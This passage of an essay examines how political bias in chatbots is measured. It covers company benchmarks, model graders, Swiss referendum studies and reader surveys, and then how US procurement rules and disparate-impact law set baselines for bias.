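The companies that make chatbots have also published tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one with about 500 prompts. OpenAI took its 100 topics from the platforms of the major American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, two with a mild liberal or conservative slant, and two in emotionally charged language from either side. A model called GPT-5 thinking graded the answers on five axes:

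- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: repeating and amplifying the slant of the question.
- Personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one side when there are several legitimate views and the user has not asked for only one.
- Political refusals: declining to answer without a valid reason.

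The scale runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias appeared mainly in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate its own standard of objectivity, and even these scored above zero. The effective baseline is therefore above zero, so a 30% reduction in a model's raw score closes more than 30% of the gap between the model and the reference answers. If the reference answers scored 0.04, for example, a 30% reduction from 0.10 to 0.07 would close half the gap.

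OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Those responses include many that aren't about politics, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

### Anthropic's test of opposed requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses equal treatment as its baseline. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from current American politics. The two prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposite sides, such as help with an argument about Democratic or Republican healthcare policy. The prompts cover nine types of task, from persuasive essays to jokes.

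Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. To count as even-handed, a model had to engage equally with both requests, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

This is a test of neutral treatment, and a model can pass it by writing two completely one-sided essays. Anthropic therefore reported separately how often the answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Anthropic also measured refusal rates, which ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

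Anthropic chose the topics, provided the grader and made two of the six models. It used a system prompt to tell the Claude models to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that differences in setup may have affected the results, and published the prompts and grading instructions so others could repeat the test.

Testing for equal treatment also means assuming that the two requests deserve equal answers. If the evidence for one policy is much stronger, an honest essay for the opposing policy will be weaker, and the grader may count the difference as bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that focused on accuracy appeared biased because the facts favoured one side.

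### Models that grade models

In both tests, the grader may share the faults of the models it grades. A company trains its models towards its own idea of balance, so a grader from the same company may prefer answers that fit that idea.

Anthropic checked for this by repeating part of the grading with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on the even-handedness of about 92% of individual pairs, and with Claude Opus 4.1 on about 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time.

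Much of the 92% agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement also doesn't show that the graders are right, since two models can make the same mistake.

Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave the models. For even-handedness, the correlation between Sonnet 4.5's and Opus 4.1's scores was above 0.99, and between Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's it was 0.86. For acknowledging opposing views, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.76. The lower figures for GPT-5 suggest that graders from one company share some scoring tendencies. With only six models, though, an outlier such as Llama 4 can strongly affect a correlation.

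An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as graders on a sample of 250 prompts. Both had the same instructions, but GPT-5 applied them more leniently in some cases. They disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only noted that the issue was complex and never did what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed both kinds of pair.

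### Scores for 2026 models

Anthropic returned to the subject before the American midterm elections in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). According to the website AI Productivity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% for political neutrality and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95%. Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's paired prompts on other companies' models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026).

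| Company | Anthropic's test, November 2025 | Phan and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 82% |

Grok's fall from 96% to 53% may reflect a real change in the model, but the two columns are not directly comparable. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the grader, and they describe the test as checking whether a model helps both sides or declines both, which is simpler than comparing the depth of two answers.

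### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues argue that a model can favour one side through caveats, emphasis and tone even when it takes no position. GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when they asked it to criticise Christianity. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it first declined to make a "blanket attack", then offered a shorter critique of particular laws and movements.

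The benchmark contains 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. The sentiment score measures how similarly a model writes about the two topics in a pair, and the helpfulness score measures how fully it answers. The helpfulness score helps identify models that achieve balance by hedging everything.

The training method rewards the same two qualities, balance and helpfulness. For each topic used to train balance, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning one. It then rates the trained model's answer from 1 to 5, where 3 means halfway between the two and earns the highest reward. This reward is multiplied by the one for helpfulness, so a balanced answer that tells the user little gets a low score.

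Training Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts raised its sentiment score from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the larger models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% for sentiment and 87.6% for helpfulness. Training also raised Qwen3-14B's score on Anthropic's paired prompts from 82% to 98%. Giving Claude models Anthropic's even-handedness instructions raised their sentiment scores but lowered their helpfulness scores by about as much.

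The researchers compute the second score, "Helpfulness Consistency", by averaging the judge's separate ratings of each answer, so despite its name it does not measure consistency. A model that fully helps one side and half-helps the other scores 75%, the same as a model whose help averages 75% on each side. The result on Anthropic's pairs is therefore better evidence that the training made the model treat opposing requests alike.

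The training also builds in a baseline, because "halfway" depends on the two sample answers. If the left-leaning sample were at −8 on some scale and the right-leaning one at +4, the model would learn to treat −2 as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they have not tested samples written by people. They also point out that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus. As an alternative, they suggest a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people would discuss each policy and recommend a position for models to follow.

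### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referenda

The midpoint between parties is easier to locate in Switzerland than in most countries, because six major parties sit in its parliament and voters decide national questions several times a year. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used both facts to test whether models' questionnaire answers predict how they would vote.

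Barmettler gave language models the 75 questions from Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views, and compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 clustered to the left of parliament's average position. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Neither a model's country of origin nor whether its license was open or closed predicted its position.

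Barmettler then put 48 national referenda, held between March 2021 and March 2026, to nine flagship models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the main version, each model read the short German summary from the official voters' booklet and had to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these questions, so Barmettler compared the other eight models' votes with the parties' official recommendations.

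The leftward lean disappeared on the referenda, where five of the eight models agreed most with a moderate party called The Centre, and Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals, who are also moderate. The models' average agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with The Centre on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it would favour in the referenda.

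Part of the fall in agreement comes from the deviation measure. Smartvote answers run from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes", with "rather no" at 25 and "rather yes" at 75. Barmettler squared the differences, so a model that answers "rather yes" and a politician who answers "rather no" still score 75% agreement. On a yes-or-no ballot, the same two would not agree at all. This difference can lower every party's figure, but Barmettler argues it cannot explain why the left-wing parties fell from first place.

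Two of the models rejected almost everything:

| Model | No votes, all 48 referenda | No votes when "yes" was progressive (23) | No votes when "yes" was conservative (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 83% | 78% | 88% |

Neither model's two rates differ by more than chance would explain. This is a status quo preference, meaning a preference for the existing arrangement whichever side proposes to change it. It looks neutral when the baseline is equal treatment of left and right, but far from neutral when the baseline is what Swiss voters decided, because they approved about half of the proposals. GPT-5.4 voted yes on 48% of them and matched 47 of the 48 outcomes. Grok matched 60%, while a model that always voted no would have matched about half.

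A status quo preference also helps to explain the move to the centre. Barmettler notes that the left-wing parties more often recommended change, so a model that becomes more cautious about change will agree with them less, even if its left-right views stay the same. Barmettler suggests that the caution arises because referenda present concrete trade-offs, while questionnaires cover principles. That contrast seems too sharp. One Smartvote question is about a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, while the short referendum summaries did not. The two tests also covered different proposals, which could account for some of the shift.

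Memory is another possible explanation, since the models may have read about the results during training. Barmettler compared referenda held before and after the release of six models and found no significant drop in how often the models matched the outcome, though there were few later referenda. A party in the middle is likely to be on the winning side more often than one at either end, so a model that simply remembered the results would look centrist. This casts doubt on Barmettler's claim that remembering results would not determine which party a model agrees with. But memory cannot explain Grok's or Mistral's votes, because they often went against the result.

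The language of the question strongly affected some models' answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referenda, but Mistral did so on only 50%. In German, Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals. In Romansh, it refused to answer 42% of the questions and voted yes on 82% of the rest. By the test of uniform neutrality, Mistral treats Switzerland's language communities very differently.

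### Why a score in the middle may mean nothing

A model can also score at the midpoint because it isn't responding to the questions. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, studied the Political Compass, a popular online test that places people on economic and social axes. They worked out its scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers, then tested eight models in 14 languages with many variations in wording and format.

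The researchers changed the order and labels of the options and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for a particular position or answer symbol. A model that guesses at random or always picks the first option therefore scores at the exact centre. Some of the smallest models scored near the centre, and Debevc and colleagues warn against reading that as moderation. A tester can tell the difference by checking whether a model's answers change with the question.

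The centre of the compass is not the average opinion of any public either. The test appears to have changed little since it went online in 2001, and what counts as moderate varies between countries and over time.

### Coverage in proportion to sources

An encyclopedia can choose a reference point without finding a midpoint between parties. Wikipedia's policy, for example, is to present significant views fairly and in proportion to their presence in reliable sources. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model, as a more neutral alternative. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared how the two cover 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world.

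Four models judged every article against a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy. They rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, usually in the politician's favour. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and more critical of those from parties that support equality for gay and transgender people. Wikipedia's articles favoured the latter group. The politicians' ideology explained 22% of the variation in ratings for Grokipedia and about 6% for Wikipedia.

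Vlahos and colleagues tested whether using Wikipedia's own standard favoured Wikipedia by removing the definition from the prompt and repeating the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. The judges gave the same rating as before in 86% of cases.

The judges differed far more over how many articles were neutral:

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
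| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

If a rule required 80% of articles to be neutral, both encyclopedias would pass with DeepSeek as the judge and fail with Claude or Grok. With Mistral, only Wikipedia would pass. Yet every judge rated Wikipedia as more neutral, including Grok, which had written the other encyclopedia. A comparison between two systems is therefore more reliable here than either system's score, although nobody has checked the ratings against those of human readers.

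None of the judges counted sources, so the study tests whether a model would rate the coverage as proportionate. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring the press directly. They had four models summarise centrist news reports of 1,018 political events, then used software to measure how closely each summary resembled left-leaning and right-leaning reports of the same event. The models were nearly balanced. Gemini leaned right of GPT by only 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. The result depends on how the outlets were classified, because moving one newspaper from "centre" to "left" would change both the reports the models summarised and the reports used for comparison.

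### Slant as readers see it

The remaining baseline is readers' own judgement. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports on a study in which 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views.

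Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. On average, participants saw the answers from Google and DeepSeek as indistinguishable from neutral.

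The result is harder to dismiss because people in both parties agreed. If people judged an answer only by its distance from their own views, Democrats should often have seen moderate answers as leaning right. Many instead saw a lean to the left, so either they were judging by a shared idea of the centre or the answers they read were to the left of their own views.

The study ranks xAI very differently from Anthropic's test, in which Grok 4 scored 96%. The two used different model versions and also measured different things. In the study, models answered questions such as whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, and readers judged which side each answer favored. Anthropic's test mostly compares the help a model gives with requests from opposite sides. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still recommend abolition when a user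 asks what should happen.

A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and participants considered the resulting answers better. One Alibaba model had produced an argument for abolishing the death penalty that didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. With the neutral instruction, a Google model produced strong arguments on both sides and a statement that there was no consensus.

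Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who co-wrote the study, thinks some facts and principles should outweigh readers' perceptions. Readers can see a true statement as slanted and a false one as neutral. Surveys of this size also cost too much to repeat for every new model, so Hall suggests surveying small groups occasionally and training models to predict their reactions, which models could not yet do accurately in 2025. That would bring back the problem of models grading models, but their grades could be checked against human judgements.

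Hall also warns that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo. If a chatbot tells everyone in the city that there are good arguments on both sides of the road charge, and its answers influence opinion at all, some residents may decide to leave things as they are. Drivers would then keep entering the centre for free, which is what the opponents wanted.

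## Writing a baseline into law and procurement

Companies that test their own chatbots for bias choose their own baselines and can change them at will. A baseline in a contract or statute binds people who didn't choose it, and they can lose money or business if they miss it. American law has taken two approaches to bias in AI. Federal rules for buying language models initially focused on what developers intended, while disparate-impact law concerns whether a practice disadvantages a group, regardless of intent.

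### What the executive order forbids

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the output.

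The rule for developers covers only judgments they encode intentionally, so it does not apply when a model favours one party because of an accident in its training data. The rule also exempts judgments that the user asked for or can readily find out about, and the order lets vendors meet this condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A developer could therefore slant a model on purpose and disclose the slant, which is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. The ban on manipulating responses might still apply to that developer, depending on what "manipulate" means.

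The order describes DEI as including the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Calling an output manipulated requires an unmanipulated distribution to compare it with. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, and the baseline for those pictures is the historical record. But the order gives no baseline for a picture of "a doctor", and the model's output without a diversity instruction cannot serve as one, for the reasons Grimmelmann and colleagues gave in the Gemini case.

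DEI is also the only dogma the order lists. "Such as" allows for others, but a vendor can be sure only of DEI. The two principles may conflict, because the order counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias as DEI. Psychologists have run many experiments on unconscious bias, with disputed results, and a truthful answer about hiring might have to discuss them.

### The budget office's memo

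The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to tell agencies how to apply it. The guidance, memo M-26-04, came out on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". An agency buying a language model has to request four things from the vendor:

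- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials or other guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias evaluations. As an example of such an evaluation, the memo gives paired prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic uses. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo lapses after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

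None of this sets a baseline for the models' answers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that the memo only makes vendors supply information and does not prohibit the purchase of any particular model. A vendor that fails to meet a requirement the contract calls "material" could still lose the contract or face a suit under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who defraud the government. The firm also finds it odd that the memo should inform the paperwork for image generators only "where practicable", although the order's best-known complaints were about pictures.

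One footnote in the memo sensibly narrows the rule. OMB expects truth-seeking to matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

Individual agencies can go further than the memo, as the Department of Energy has. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May, makes bias testing and a mitigation plan mandatory in solicitations. It also lists independent tests, including prompt-pair analysis and checks for drift (changes in a model's behaviour over time). For now, it exempts the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's facilities.

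The letter contains two standards. It defines ideological neutrality partly by what developers intentionally encode, as the order does, but it defines algorithmic bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes". A model could therefore satisfy the rule on what developers encode and still count as biased. The letter calls for minimum accuracy thresholds but sets no numerical limit on unfairness in outcomes and specifies no distribution to compare them with.

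### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that other agencies buy through, so its standard wording affects many purchases besides its own. It published a draft AI clause in March 2026, revised it in June and issued a final version at the end of September.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included both a test of aim and a test of output. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles, again singled out DEI as dogma, and dropped the order's exemption for judgments that users can readily discover. It also let the government test a system at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", using its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the June draft required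 the government to disclose its benchmarks only if it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor.

The June draft drew more than 75 comments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, objected that firms that only operate another company's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

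The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments are mostly gone. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". It can also now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem.

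The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause applies when an agency buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

### Testing the aim and testing the answers

GSA's successive drafts shifted the rule's emphasis from a vendor's aim to its model's output, and this change can reverse a verdict. The table compares verdicts on three invented vendors. The first column of verdicts uses the executive order's rule for developers, including its exemption for disclosed judgments. The second uses a test that compares answers to requests from opposite sides.

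| Vendor | Rule against encoding judgments | Test of opposed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Hides an instruction to favour one party, but the model ignores it | Breach | Pass |
| Gives no such instruction, but the answers favour one party | No breach | Fail |
| Publishes an instruction to favour one party, and the model obeys | No breach | Fail |

A vendor can comply with a test of aim before it sells anything, because it knows its own intentions. But a purchasing officer, like any outsider, can seldom check those intentions, and the vendor's documents may reveal little about them. A test of output applies to what the government will use, but a vendor can't tell whether its model will pass unless it knows the test's baseline and tolerance.

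The choice of tolerance matters. Suppose an agency tests a model on 200 pairs of opposed requests and requires even treatment in at least 95% of them. A model that treats 95% of such pairs evenly in the long run would still fail about 42% of the time by chance. The pass mark also affects which vendors can sell. On the paired prompts that Phan and colleagues ran, a 90% threshold would have narrowly admitted GPT-5.5 and excluded Grok 4.3.

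"Unsolicited" hints at a baseline, which is what the user asked for. If an official requests a summary of a farm subsidy bill, and the model adds a paragraph on the bill's effects on black farmers or on wasteful public spending, the addition is unsolicited, but it could be either a political aside or the most useful part of the summary. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and that it could mean "very different things to different people" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

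Another part of the clause has a clearer baseline. It requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases output bias. The updated model is compared with the model before the change, so the baseline moves with every update. Small changes could add up without triggering a notice, as with the hiring tool that a company replaces every year, unless the agency also compared each version with the first one it accepted.

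### The Pentagon's templates

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department not to use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He gave its chief digital and AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which was to be a primary criterion for purchases. R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, which quotes the order, asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's strategy, criticises the strategy for making an undefined criterion so important.

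A further memo, dated 20 October 2026, provides template wording but does not include a measure. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and that the memo includes three templates: a form for choosing which documents a purchase requires, language for soliciting bids and language for contracts. Each part of the department may adapt them to its own purchase and level of risk. This flexibility makes sense for an organisation that buys both office software and intelligence tools, but it could lead two offices to ask for different evidence about the same model.

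### Arguments over the purchasing rules

Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who helped officials define "woke AI" for the order, defended it in City Journal. He concedes that "the choice of values is inevitable", because every developer builds values into its model. In his view, the order leaves companies free to choose their own values and limits only what the government will buy. David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, described the planned contract terms as a standard of truthfulness, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

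The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025) quotes Alan Rozenshtein, one of Grimmelmann's co-authors on the lack of neutral baselines, who concluded that the order was probably constitutional and its principles reasonable, "if imperfectly articulated". His positions are consistent, because a buyer is surely entitled to specify a standard that isn't neutral. But Rufo's concession applies to the government's values as much as to a developer's, which is a reason to write those values into the contract instead of calling them neutral. Rufo also hopes that federal contracts will influence the whole industry. If they do, private users will get the government's baseline too, which weakens the argument that the order only affects what agencies buy.

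The critics disagree with one another. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute, argued that the order would make companies conform to the administration's ideology. The free-market R Street Institute called neutrality a worthy aspiration that is hard to enforce as policy.

Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that enforcement has been too weak. Under OMB's memo, agencies rely on vendors' own evaluations, users' complaints go to the vendor, and existing contracts need to be amended only "to the extent practicable". A coalition that included Hickok's organisation told OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial in its output, but agencies kept expanding its use. This is a serious objection, because a rule presented as treating all ideologies alike must also be applied to slants the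 government doesn't mind.

The financial penalty may also be slight, and would matter far less to a vendor than losing the government as a customer. The executive order charges vendors for the cost of removing a model after a breach, but GSA's final clause caps that liability at 25% of the affected order. Hickok notes that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. If the new clause applied to an order at that price, the cap would be about ten cents.

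The Brennan Center's fear looks better founded for the March draft than for the final clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the pared-back version leaves less opportunity for "political weaponization", though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" wording and took it as a sign of how unworkable the requirement had been. But contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods connected with the principles.

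### The four-fifths rule

Some supporters of the order wanted it to reach further, into hiring and lending. In *Trump Can Un-Woke AI By Addressing Disparate Impact*, Padfield (2025) argues that disparate impact doctrine is itself an ideology and that the order should have named it. Under this doctrine, a policy can be discriminatory if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody meant it to. Padfield says the doctrine often forces institutions to alter outcomes until all groups are statistically equal.

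The best-known test in this area is looser than that. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. If *s* is the share of a group that gets through a selection procedure, the guidelines compare each group with whichever group did best:

impact ratio = *s*(group) / *s*(most successful group).

A group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the best-treated group's rate. The baseline is therefore the best-treated group, and the allowed shortfall is a fifth of that group's rate.

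In a hypothetical case, 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs. A program screens the applications, and recruiters choose from those that pass.

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied, then hired | 30 of 100 (30%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 0.80 |
| Applied, then passed the screen | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Passed the screen, then hired | 30 of 60 (50%) | 24 of 45 (53%) | 1.07 |

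The company just complies when measured from application to hire, but the screen alone fails. The ratio of women's to men's success rates is 0.75 at the screen and 1.07 at the last stage, which multiply to 0.80 overall. Recruiters who slightly favour women can therefore bring the overall ratio up to the threshold despite a failing screen. A vendor whose contract covers only the screen would want the overall figure used, while a woman rejected by the screen would want the screen's figure used.

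The Supreme Court faced almost this situation in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut gave employees a written test before considering them for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of the black candidates and 80% of the white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 of the 48 black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%), so black candidates did better overall. The Court held, five to four, that this final result did not excuse the test, because the law protects each person's opportunity to compete and not only the group's total. On that reasoning, the 0.75 in the invented case is the figure that matters for applicants the program screened out.

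The choice of comparison pool can matter as much as the choice of stage. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a suburban district near St. Louis had filled 3.7% of its recent teaching vacancies with black teachers. Black people made up 15.4% of teachers in the area including the city, and 5.7% excluding it. The Court sent the case back to decide which labour market to use. Using applicant figures avoids this problem, but an employer's bad reputation may put people off applying. The guidelines let agencies find adverse impact even above the four-fifths line if the employer's conduct discouraged a group from applying.

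A ratio is also a crude measure of deviation. If the best-treated group has a 90% success rate, another group's rate can be 18 points lower and still comply, but if the best rate is 5%, the permitted gap is one point. The ratio also does not account for sample size. In the invented case, the difference between 30% and 24% is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance, while the gap at the screen is 2.1 standard errors and significant at the usual 5% level. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, the overall ratio would still be 0.80, but the gap would be three standard errors. The guidelines let agencies act on a small difference that is statistically and practically significant, and disregard a large one based on few people.

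Because the baseline is another group's result, a company can comply by lowering that result. If the program passed 56 men instead of 60, the screen's ratio would rise from 0.75 to just over 0.80 without any more women passing. Passing three more women instead would raise the ratio to 0.80 and be better for the applicants.

An employer that fails the four-fifths test can still defend the practice under the Civil Rights Act of 1991 by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can respond with a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The four-fifths line is therefore the point at which the employer has to give reasons, much like the *pro tanto* limit that Patten describes. Padfield's description fits a rule with no tolerance and no defence, which American employment law has never had. His point about incentives is stronger, since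 an employer who fears a lawsuit may adjust the numbers before anyone asks for a justification.

### Enforcement after 2025

Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing these cases. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against employers, decided to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

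But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and workers can still sue. In May 2025, a federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed applicants aged 40 and over to jointly pursue a claim that Workday's screening software disadvantages older people.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median.

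The law sets no pass mark, so the company in the invented case would have to publish the screen's 0.75, but this law would let it keep using the screen. The publication requirement helps only if someone checks compliance. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 possible breaches.

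Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unlawful differential treatment or impact. Because the definition was limited to unlawful differences, the act took its baseline from existing discrimination law. The legislature postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law starts in January 2027 and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review of decisions, so the state has moved from a duty about outcomes towards duties about procedure. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group.

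The European Union's AI Act addresses bias largely through requirements on data. Developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, must examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the place and setting of that use. In effect, the population the system serves is the baseline for the inputs, but the Act gives no number and does not specify what the outputs should look like. These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them for such systems until December 2027.

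### A vendor under both sets of rules

The federal purchasing rules and the state laws apply to the same products. On the day OMB issued its memo, Trump signed another order, in which he objected that Colorado's law might force models to produce "false results" to avoid a differential impact. If a user asks how many American engineers are women, there is a true answer and no reason to change it. A hiring score is different if the program learned from past hiring decisions, because an accurate score then predicts what earlier recruiters would have done. Calling any adjustment of that score false means accepting the assumption that Friedler and colleagues named "what you see is what you get".

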